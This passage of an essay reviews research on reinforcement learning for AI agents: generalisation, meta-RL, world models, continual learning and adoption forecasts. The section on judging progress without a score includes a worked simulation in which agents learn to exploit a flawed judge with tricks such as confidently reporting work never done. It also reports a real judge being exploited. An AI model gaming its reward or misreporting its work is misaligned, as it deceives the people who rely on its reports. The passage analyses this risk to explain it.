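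*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* separately tests how agents handle changes to a tool's name and changes to what it does. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, by imitation or by RL, until it solved nearly all the tasks that used a simulated set of map and calculation tools. Then they altered the tools. Some changes were cosmetic, such as replacing a tool's name with a random code. Others kept the name but changed the tool's function and description, so that a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1. Both types of training left the model vulnerable to such changes. The RL agents paid more attention to the meaning of a tool's description, but they were poor at recognising when a task had become impossible. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which encourages agents to reach an answer and gives them little reason to stop.

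Error messages are another part of the interface that training may have covered poorly. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) exposed an agent trained with RL on working tools to temporary failures, where the sensible response is often to repeat the request. Of the agent's 808 failed responses, 428 were incorrect tool requests, typically to the same tool with slightly altered settings. In the other 380, it made no request and often told the user to try again later. A second agent, trained with deliberately varied tools, failed 702 times. Based on the paper's percentages, it made no request about 240 times and an incorrect request about 462 times, so more incorrect requests offset some of the gain from giving up less often.

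*OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 runs from before and after RL. After RL, its agent recovered from failed commands and checked its own changes more often, but recovery was still the weakest of the abilities measured. The paper suggests that RL alone may not be enough to teach recovery.

### From one environment to another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes) and BabyAI (following instructions in a small grid world). This is much closer to a new kind of task than a change of card colour, though the agent still receives a stated goal. The results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percentage points, were:

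| Environment used for RL | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Averaged over the five runs, the model gained about 41 points in the settings it had trained in and about 3 points in others. Training helped much more with new tasks within the same setting. When the same model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

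Training in one environment sometimes made the model much worse in another. After RL in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. The model may have learned to rely on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop doesn't. But the same training slightly improved its scores in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also lack such a list, so this can't be the whole explanation.

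These were small models, each trained in a single environment, whereas commercial developers train on many at once. Xi and colleagues found that training across several environments improved overall results. The study shows that RL on one task doesn't automatically produce a general agent, but it can't show how far broad training carries over. ARC-AGI-3 is a purer test of how agents handle a new kind of task, because its games come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it with minimal software, which shows that a leading model can often work out unstated rules. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to know how much practice it had with similar puzzles.

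### AREX-2: from programming to research

Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence report a more optimistic result in *AREX-2*. They propose that improving a solution over many rounds is a general skill, so a model could learn it on tasks with reliable scores and then use it on tasks without them. They built new training examples from machine learning and programming tasks, and tested the resulting agent on research questions as well.

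AREX-2 learned by imitation, not RL. The examples came from a teacher agent that worked on each task for hours, often with hundreds of tool calls, and saw a score after every round. The team kept runs that followed the rules and ended with a high score, even if some rounds had gone badly. In training, the failed attempts stayed in the model's context, but only the steps that made progress counted towards the loss. This gave the model practice in responding to failures, which Ross's racing network had lacked, without teaching it to repeat them.

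On research questions, AREX-2 outscored two older agents from the same organisation. The scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | AREX, 4 billion parameters | AREX, 122 billion | AREX-2, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 70.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 40.6 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| GAIA | 81.6 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| DeepSearchQA | 78.5 | 89.9 | 93.8 |

Qian and colleagues read this as transfer, because they had added no new research examples. But they started from Qwen3.8-27B and give no research scores for that model before they trained it. *AREX* (2026) compares the older agents with the Qwen3.5 models they came from, so AREX-2 also had a newer starting point. A better base model could explain some or all of its lead. AREX-2's training data also still included all the research examples from the older agents, so research questions were not new to it.

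The same problem affects the most impressive comparison. With about 140 model calls per BrowseComp question, AREX-2 was more than 12 points ahead of the 122-billion-parameter agent, although neither agent was told whether its current answer was right. AREX-2 may have learned to use extra rounds well, or Qwen3.8 may already have been better at it. One way to find out would be to train two copies of Qwen3.8-27B, one on the research data alone and one with the programming and machine learning runs added.

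MLE-bench Lite measures how often an agent earns a medal in machine learning competitions, one of the domains AREX-2 was trained on. Qwen3.8-27B earned a medal 28.8% of the time on its own, and 68.2% with written advice and more rounds. With the same advice and number of rounds, AREX-2 reached 81.8%. Training added 13.6 points, while the advice and extra rounds added 39.4. This is good evidence that the training worked on new instances of a familiar task, which is a weaker claim than that it transfers to research.

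### New abilities or better odds?

If RL only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, then the limits of its base model are also the limits of the trained agent in any unfamiliar setting. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it at least once is

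$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems per attempt. On average, it solves 5% of them with one attempt at each and 99.9% with 128. Suppose RL raises the chance to 50% on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. The trained model then solves 40% on average with one attempt at each, but it can never solve more than 80%, however many attempts it gets.

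The real results followed this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Over one training run, the success rate for single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

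Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 questions that the base model answered correctly, they found at least one sound line of reasoning. Programming problems are also hard to solve by guessing, because the code has to pass tests.

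Two studies support the view that RL mostly draws out abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that RL changed the model's token probabilities most at the start of a response. Once the researchers supplied a suitable opening, RL added little to Qwen3-14B's accuracy on mathematics, so much of what this model learned from RL was apparently how to begin a response.

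One possible reply is that researchers stop RL too early. Yue and colleagues left open whether far more training would eventually take a model past what its base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* offers some support. It found that sustained training produced a real improvement in reasoning, though a modest one compared with the effect of better formatting.

Another reply is that mathematics problems are the wrong test for agents, because the model never has to act on information it didn't have at the start. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training over many turns might give a different result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a search tool. In the hardest category of questions, the second search depended on the result of the first,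 such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. They trained one copy of the model by imitation and another by RL on the same 200 questions, then gave every model 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

| Type of problem (100 of each) | Solved at least once by the base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
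| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model solved five questions that the base model never solved in 64 attempts, and failed on one that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training left out, the RL model gained three problems and lost three, so some gains and losses occur even without training on the task. The base model might also be able to solve some of the five questions, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

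The difference between RL and imitation in the same experiment is more convincing. The RL model solved nine dependent-search questions that the imitation model didn't, and the reverse happened once. Zhai and colleagues also found that RL mainly improved how the agent used the information it retrieved, by making the base model's more successful strategies more likely. That finding fits Yue and colleagues' account better than the headline claim does.

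For long tasks, the two accounts can both be true. If a job needs 20 correct decisions in a row, a base model that gets each one right half the time would complete it about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the chance per decision to 95%, the model completes the job 36% of the time. The base model could already get each decision right, but nobody would have seen it finish the job in any practical number of attempts. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* still describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached", and lists scarce rewards and the huge number of possible actions among the reasons.

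Imitating a stronger model is less restricted. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. That makes AREX-2's claim more plausible, since a teacher agent wrote its training examples, but someone must first build a teacher that can do the task.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

Dwarkesh argues that for RL to work well, a domain needs to be "grindable" as well as have checkable results. By "grindable" he means that developers can run huge numbers of attempts in parallel, each from an identical starting point. Coding tasks are grindable because a developer can give each of a thousand agents its own copy of the same program. GRPO's comparisons between attempts also depend on identical starting points.

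His main evidence is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary websites and applications. Software can easily check whether an order went through or a form arrived, yet he thinks progress has been much slower than in programming or mathematics. His explanation is that if a developer sent a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect and block them. Copies of such sites would solve this, but they currently take a lot of work to build.

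He gives no scores, and the answer depends on whether partly finished tasks count. In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, the agent with its full scaffold completed nine of the 40 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but its partial-credit score was 55.9. An agent that fills in most of a booking form correctly but never submits it could earn much of the partial credit, though its user would have no booking. Computer use looks far from solved if only completed tasks count, while the partial score suggests that the agent can do many of the steps but often fails to finish. With only 40 tasks, the completion rate has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. The figures also describe one agent at one time, so they can't show whether progress has been slow.

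Even if progress in computer use has been slow, a shortage of repeatable attempts is only one possible explanation. Dwarkesh mentions two others, that models see much less high-quality visual material than text in pretraining and that video fills the context window faster. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate copies of applications themselves. Xiaomi's agents already build programs that imitate office software for MiMo's training, though these may differ from the real software in ways that matter.

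His argument is stronger for work that no copy could reproduce. Starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign may take months, and nobody can start over a thousand times to try different approaches. Markets and opponents also change in the meantime. Developers hope that practice on enough repeatable tasks will produce an agent that can plan and learn in these settings too. Xi and colleagues found that practice in one environment did little to improve performance in the others, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. But they trained in five small environments, and developers can build thousands.

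Dwarkesh also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse when their context is longer in use than in training. Dwarkesh takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was talking about the length of the text, not the kind of work. A direct test would be to leave a whole type of work, such as negotiation, out of training and measure how performance on it changes as developers add environments of other types.

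## Which algorithmic advances would let a model act in unfamiliar settings unaided?

An agent in a setting outside its training, like a new employee at an unfamiliar company, has to find out how the systems work, predict what will happen when it changes something, remember what it learns, and judge whether the work is going well when nobody scores it. Researchers have made progress on each of these abilities, but mostly one at a time and in small simulated environments.

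### Finding out how things work

Ordinary RL rewards exploration only if it helps within the same attempt, as reading the test file did in the auth.ts job. If an agent spends a whole attempt learning how a program works and then runs out of time, its reward is zero, the same as if it had learned nothing. *Meta-reinforcement learning* (meta-RL) adds up the reward over several attempts at one task, so training can reward an early attempt for helping later ones succeed.

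Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, apply this to language models with a method named LaMer:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. The software resets the environment to the same starting point, and the agent tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt.
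4. The trial ends when the agent succeeds or has used three attempts.
5. The training software credits each attempt with its own reward and a discounted share of the rewards that came later.

If reward comes only at the end of an attempt, and ignoring any discount within attempts, the return for attempt $n$ is

$$G_n = R_n + \gamma R_{n+1} + \gamma^2 R_{n+2} + \dots$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes later attempts count for more. The model's parameters stay the same throughout a trial, so it can improve only by using what is now in its prompt. RL also trains the reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows each one.

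Suppose an unfamiliar accounting program has four export commands, and only one produces the file the user wants. The agent gets two attempts, each long enough either to try one command or to read the manual, which names the right one. The value of $\gamma$ is 0.6, LaMer's usual setting.

| Strategy | Succeeds on attempt 1 | Succeeds on attempt 2 | Average reward, attempt 1 only | Average return over both attempts |
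|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, then guess again from the other three | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 |
| Read the manual, then use the right command | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

Ordinary RL would teach the agent to guess, while meta-RL would teach it to read the manual if the discount factor $\gamma$ is high enough. The two strategies have the same expected return when $0.25 + 0.25\gamma = \gamma$, or $\gamma = 1/3$, and guessing has the higher return below that value.

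*MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. With two attempts, the return for the first is $R_1 + \gamma(R_2 - R_1)$, which equals $(1-\gamma)R_1 + \gamma R_2$. A better first result never lowers this return, so the agent can't gain by failing the first attempt on purpose to leave room for improvement. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the first result hardly affects the return, and the agent can use that attempt to explore.

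Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Sokoban, WebShop and Minesweeper, a game of locating hidden mines from clues. GiGPO was the strongest ordinary RL method they tested, and it used the same number of attempts per update as the method they compared it with. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Environment | Ordinary RL, one attempt | Ordinary RL, three attempts | Meta-RL, one attempt | Meta-RL, three attempts |
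|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

The agent trained with ordinary RL gained little from extra attempts, and its attempts were less varied. The meta-RL agent did worse on its first attempt in two of the three environments, but much better by its third. That tradeoff makes sense when a user can wait for a third attempt, but not when the first is final.

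Including only the reflections, which are short lessons, in the prompt instead of a full record raised the Minesweeper score from 74.4% to 80.5%. Scores in the other two environments rose slightly.

The researchers also trained on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested on two others. Meta-RL reached 81.0% on tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and 50.2% on tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. These are large gains, but cooling a tomato in the fridge is a lot like heating one in the microwave, and the commands were the same as in training.

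LaMer's main weakness is that it requires the agent to be able to retry a task. Someone has to reset the environment and tell the agent whether it succeeded, but an agent that sends the wrong invoice for an accountant can't take it back. Training also took about twice as long as ordinary RL because each attempt has to wait for the previous one to finish.

### Predicting what an action will do

An agent that can predict consequences needs fewer experiments, and might avoid sending the invoice at all. A *world model* predicts what an environment will do in response to an action. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains the same language model to predict and to act, without any reward for completing tasks at the prediction stage:

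1. The model acts in the environment, and the software records the history, the action and the actual result at every step.
2. A separate model, trained on a tenth of these records, tries to predict the rest. The software keeps only about one in ten of those it consistently gets right, so that training concentrates on the harder ones.
3. The model being trained receives a history and an action, reasons about them and writes the result it expects.
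4. An *embedding model* turns the prediction and the actual result into lists of numbers, which point in similar directions if the texts have similar meanings.
5. The model earns a reward of 1 if the two are close enough and 0 if they aren't, and GRPO updates it.

The distance between a prediction $\hat s$ and the actual result $s$ is

$$d = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat s), E(s)\big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding model. In ALFWorld, the agent might go to a side table and find a mug, a pepper shaker and a tomato. A prediction that lists the same three things in another order would probably earn the reward.

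The alternative is to imitate recorded transitions by training the model to predict the exact text of each result, token by token. That would penalise a reordered list, or "leaps" where the original said "jumps". The researchers compared the two methods using a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and an 8-billion-parameter one on τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer service requests from a simulated user.

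| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Imitating recorded transitions | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| World model RL | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL on tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Imitating recorded transitions, then RL on tasks | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| World model RL, then RL on tasks | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Learning to predict results more than doubled the ALFWorld score before the model received any reward for completing a task. A control that rewarded only the correct format reached 15.1%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. However, RL on tasks raised the ALFWorld score by far more, and the prediction stage worked best as preparation for RL.

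The agents did worse after imitation training than with no training, but comparing imitation with the world model RL isn't quite fair. The RL let the model reason before each prediction, while the recordings used for imitation contained no reasoning, so some of the gap may come from the reasoning rather than the reward.

Closeness in meaning is also a rough measure. "All 40 tests passed" and "39 of 40 tests passed" are nearly the same sentence, but an agent that confuses them will stop too early. Weaker models had trouble turning better predictions into better decisions. The 7-billion-parameter model that did well on ALFWorld gained little on τ²-Bench.

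The bigger limitation for unfamiliar settings is that the researchers tested the agent in the same environment where it practised. On ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution, adding the prediction stage raised the score after RL from 79.2% to 90.1%, so some of the knowledge carried over within the same simulator. This doesn't show that the agent could predict how a new company's software will respond. However, an agent could compare its predictions with results while it works, and learn from a wrong prediction that it has misunderstood something, even if nobody scores the task.

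### Keeping what was learned

An agent can store what it learns in its context window, along with notes it reloads later, or in its weights. Learning in context is fast and easy to undo, but it takes up space and can be lost when the context is compacted. If the agent instead learns by updating its weights, the learning uses no space in the prompt and survives a restart, but the update can damage what the model already knew.

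This damage, known as *catastrophic forgetting*, happens because tasks share parameters. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that an update that fits new data can change the network's internal representations and overwrite earlier knowledge. Suppose an old skill works while a certain parameter is between 0.8 and 1.2, and a new skill needs it to be at least 1.1. If training moves the parameter from 1.0 to 1.1, the model has both skills, but if training continues to 1.4, the model loses the old one. Real skills depend on huge numbers of parameters at once, but *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that forgetting grows in proportion to how far an update moves the model.

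Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts and then measured its score on older questions. Updating all the parameters cut that score by 89%. LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, cut it by 71%. Their method, which uses a model with memory layers and changes only a few memory slots per update, cut it by 11%, and the model learned as many new facts. Even so, if ten updates in a row each cut the score by 11%, only $0.89^{10}$, or 31%, of the original would remain. The model was also learning isolated facts, which are simpler to store than skills.

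Other remedies reuse old training data or an earlier version of the model. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), the most reliable remedy available is to mix old data into the new training, which requires the developer to have kept the data. An earlier version of the model can serve as a teacher through *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model grades every token of a student model's own attempts. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to grading each of a chess student's own moves. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Thinking Machines trains a model on new material and then uses the version from before that training as its teacher, which restores lost behaviour while keeping the new knowledge.

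A teacher can also be the same model with more information in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this method where no reward function is available. A passage from the paper, quoted in a forum post by teleforce (2026), describes a 7-billion-parameter model that chose the correct tool in 42% of examples without a demonstration, and in all of them with a suitable demonstration in the prompt. Training the model to respond without the demonstration as it does with it moves knowledge from the prompt into the weights.

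Studies disagree on how well this protects old knowledge. *Denser neq Better* reports that SDPO, a related self-distillation method, caused much more forgetting than GRPO. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, suggests that the answer depends on what changes.

In the comparison, the model first trained on three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, financial questions and biology. SDFT, a form of self-distillation that uses the model's previous version as teacher, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt instead of changing the weights, improved quickly on the financial questions but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. Learning in context can therefore involve forgetting too, if new instructions displace old ones.

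The results were different for facts that had changed on Wikipedia from month to month. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on the changed facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on the changed facts without the same damage to the unchanged ones. The method that best preserved old skills was therefore poor at replacing outdated beliefs, and an agent in a new job has to do both.

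The study also included *test-time training*, in which a model updates some of its weights, without labels, on the input it is about to process. The version tested, In-place TTT, discards the update before the next input. The model trained on one year of companies' annual reports after another and had to predict from each report whether the company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It averaged 46.9%, no better than guessing, and showed no sustained improvement. This isn't surprising, since a method that resets after every document can't carry what it learned to the next one. It may still help a model handle one long input.

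*CLaaS* (2026) is closer to learning on the job. It updates the weights using feedback on what the model did in use, and retrains on saved experiences to limit forgetting. Doing this separately for each user can be expensive, because providers run models efficiently by processing thousands of requests at once with the same weights. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that serving one person with a private set of weights might use computing power over 100 times less efficiently, unless the changes fit into a small add-on like LoRA's.

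### Judging progress without a score

Whatever an agent stores, it needs feedback on which of its actions were worth repeating. LaMer gets this feedback from the environment as a success or failure signal, but unfamiliar tasks may not provide one.

The simplest substitute is for the model to assess itself. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that self-assessment doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning unless the model gets some outside information. A programming agent can get that information by running its program, but an agent that has drafted a negotiating strategy can only reread it.

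Developers can also train a *reward model* to predict human ratings, or ask another language model to act as a judge. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* gives a rare measurement of how poorly this can work. The researchers replaced the embedding model with a 235-billion-parameter judge that compared each prediction with the actual result.

| Source of the reward | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
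|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Judge, yes or no | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |

On ALFWorld, training with the judge that gave partial scores left the agent performing far worse than before. The researchers found that the judge sometimes rewarded responses that exploited it, even though it was given the correct answer, which a judge of unfamiliar work wouldn't have. The stronger model used on τ²-Bench was harmed less.

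RL magnifies a small flaw in a judge because each update changes what the agent does next. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are correct, 69% are plain failures, and 1% use a trick, such as a confident report of work the agent never did. The judge approves 80% of the correct attempts, 10% of the plain failures, and all of the tricks. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies each kind's share of attempts by $e^{0.1r}$, where $r$ is its approval rate, and then rescales the shares to total 100%.

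| Updates | Correct attempts | Tricks | Judge's average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 32% |
| 50 | 86% | 8% | 77% |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 200 | 35% | 65% | 93% |
| 300 | 7% | 93% | 99% |

The judge is very useful for the first 50 updates, and a developer who watched only its approval rate would see nothing wrong after that. If the judge had approved tricks no more often than other failures, correct attempts would have become the most common and the judge's mistakes would only have slowed training. The danger therefore comes from errors the agent can find and repeat. Developers can limit the damage by stopping early, or by having people check a sample of attempts and retraining the judge on its mistakes. Chen and colleagues add that an evaluation can have the same flaw if it relies on the same assumptions about progress as the training signal.

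A reward based on real outcomes can still mislead a model if it is noisy. In the annual report experiment, the reward depended on how share prices had moved, but much of that movement was luck. The accuracy of the model trained with GRPO fell on both past and future years, probably because GRPO reinforced predictions that were right by chance.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose basing an agent's rewards on the measurable effects of its actions. They argue that a person who rates an action before seeing its effects limits the agent to strategies that person already appreciates. In their example, a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness, and a neural network turns that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts how the network combines these signals, so a small amount of human feedback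 can guide much more automatic learning.

These measurements would give an agent in an unfamiliar setting something to learn from, but they can be poor proxies for what is good for the user. An assistant rewarded for steps might encourage someone to walk on an injured ankle. The user's complaint would have to outweigh the step count, and it might come weeks after the advice. Silver and Sutton sketch their scheme but report no experiment showing how quickly such complaints would correct the agent.

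### Would more of the current training be enough?

Dwarkesh first sets out the case that no new algorithm is necessary, then argues against it. On this view, an agent that has practised millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will have learned how to make progress despite errors and ambiguity. He estimates that during training, models learn from data about a millionth as efficiently as humans do, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn well within a session, and it keeps getting better at this. With a long enough context window, its weights might never need to change after release.

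There is some evidence for this. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of many ARC-AGI-3 games with minimal software and no updates to its weights during play. Meta-RL arguably supports it too, since LaMer uses standard RL methods and keeps the model's weights fixed during use. A developer could treat meta-RL as another way to build environments, in which each task spans several attempts. However, when Xi and colleagues trained agents in one small environment at a time, little of the gain carried over to the other environments.

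Dwarkesh replies that the most useful information appears only after release, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model makes there. By his estimate, running models for users takes 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power but does almost nothing to improve the models. He also doubts that a model can keep adding to its stored context indefinitely. People compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them generalise. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

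*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* illustrates the limits of written notes with a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries to play, writes down some advice and leaves, and the next reads all the notes before starting. No amount of advice would let the last student play well on the first try. The analogy is persuasive for skills that take practice, but agents can leave each other working programs as well as advice. The agent in Karten and colleagues' Factorio experiment did this, and a later session can run its programs without learning how to write them. Such programs should help a lot with office work that software can do, and much less with work that depends on taste or judgement.

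Silver and Sutton agree that experience has to become the main source of learning, but for a different reason. They think AI is running out of human data good enough to improve a strong agent, and that new discoveries aren't in that data anyway. The agents they propose would keep adapting to a continuous stream of experience over months or years. Their leading example is AlphaProof, which started with around 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker, and earned a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker judges every proof correctly, never changes, and allows unlimited attempts. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence for learning from experience during training, but only weak evidence about learning on the job in a courtroom or a start-up.

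In a footnote to their essay, Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within the context as learning from experience. A model with fixed weights and a years-long context could therefore satisfy them, though not Dwarkesh. Sutton takes a stricter position in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast with his former student Khurram Javed. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations, and they regard synthetic data as a mistake. If they are right, adding simulated environments will always leave gaps that only experience in use can fill. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", which is more optimistic than the published results so far justify.

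The closest existing experiment, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested agents on chains of tasks in a Gmail-like application, where each task depended on the results of the one before. Accumulated notes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-task chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its success from 0% to 40.0%. The experiment can't settle which method works better, because the models were different sizes and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent's successes, not from its own experience. Both methods did badly on chains of ten tasks.

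A better test would place two copies of one model in the same unfamiliar workplace for several months, doing a kind of work that its developers had left out of training. Both would get the same tasks, feedback and computing budget, and both could use a long context, notes and stored programs, but only one could also update its weights from its experience. Every few weeks, researchers would give both new tasks from that workplace, along with old tasks to check for forgetting. They would then repeat the experiment with models trained in ten and a hundred times as many environments.

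If the fixed copy kept pace with the other, or if adding environments kept narrowing the gap, that would favour the view that scaling up current training is enough. If the fixed copy levelled off after a few weeks while the other kept improving, and more environments didn't close the gap, Dwarkesh would be right that learning has to change the weights. If neither copy improved much, the obstacle would more likely be poor exploration or unreliable feedback than where the agent stores what it learns.

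## What does it change about putting a model to work?

An organisation that buys access to a language model still has to connect the model to its software, explain how the organisation works and check the output. In 2023 it usually also had to script the steps of each job and write a prompt for each one. Training models on whole tasks has removed much of this scripting. Forecasters disagreed about how far this would speed up adoption, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check.

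### What forecasters expected

*Scale, schlep, and systems* (Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, Planned Obsolescence, 2023) credits the progress of language models mostly to scale, meaning more computing power, data and parameters, and partly to *schlep*. Schlep is the tedious work of making a model usable, such as finding good prompts, adding fact checks, connecting tools and collecting examples for further training. One example is ChatGPT, which used basically the same technology as InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that came with a page of technical settings and attracted a small community of researchers. ChatGPT hid the settings and reached 100 million users within a few months.

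Cotra and Piper thought schlep alone might make agents built on GPT-4-level models much more useful within five years. Nobody can test that cleanly, because developers soon moved on to stronger models. Training on whole tasks also blurs the distinction between schlep and stronger models. Building thousands of environments with working tests is still schlep, but the developer does it once and every customer benefits.

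In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected most of the customer's share of this work to disappear. He argued that models already had much of the skill they needed but lacked three things: a way to learn about their employer as a new hire does, the ability to think and correct errors over long projects, and the use of an ordinary computer. He cited METR results as evidence that such gaps could close quickly. With better training, tools and scaffolding, the same GPT-4 base model went from 5% to nearly 40% on a set of agent tasks. He predicted that by 2027 firms could take on a "drop-in remote worker".

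He also predicted a jump in economic value, which he compared to a sonic boom. Weaker models take so much work to integrate that firms might not finish before the drop-in worker arrived, and the drop-in worker would need very little integration.

Aschenbrenner converted tokens into human working time by assuming that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week. At that rate, millions of tokens correspond to several months of thought, and the 700,000-token rollouts in Alibaba's largest training run to nearly three weeks. This overstates how much the models thought, because a rollout also contains text from tools. Producing weeks' worth of text also didn't make the agents reliable, as they still failed about two-fifths of the tests at the end of training.

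In *AI Timelines*, a written debate from 2023, Habryka, Cotra and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, of the research institute Epoch, gave 40.

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed partly about schlep, the tedious practical work of making AI useful. Cotra had expected useful products sooner than they came, and she expected many more practical problems before AI could greatly speed up AI research. Kokotajlo accepted that he had underestimated such delays, but thought they would add about three years to the forecast rather than multiply it. He also expected AI to do much of the schlep itself, and AI companies to benefit well before everyone else. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive worker would take years,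 perhaps as long as a decade, to spread through the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately.

Kokotajlo's median forecast is 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median at about 20 years away, half his earlier figure.

### How long a task can a model finish?

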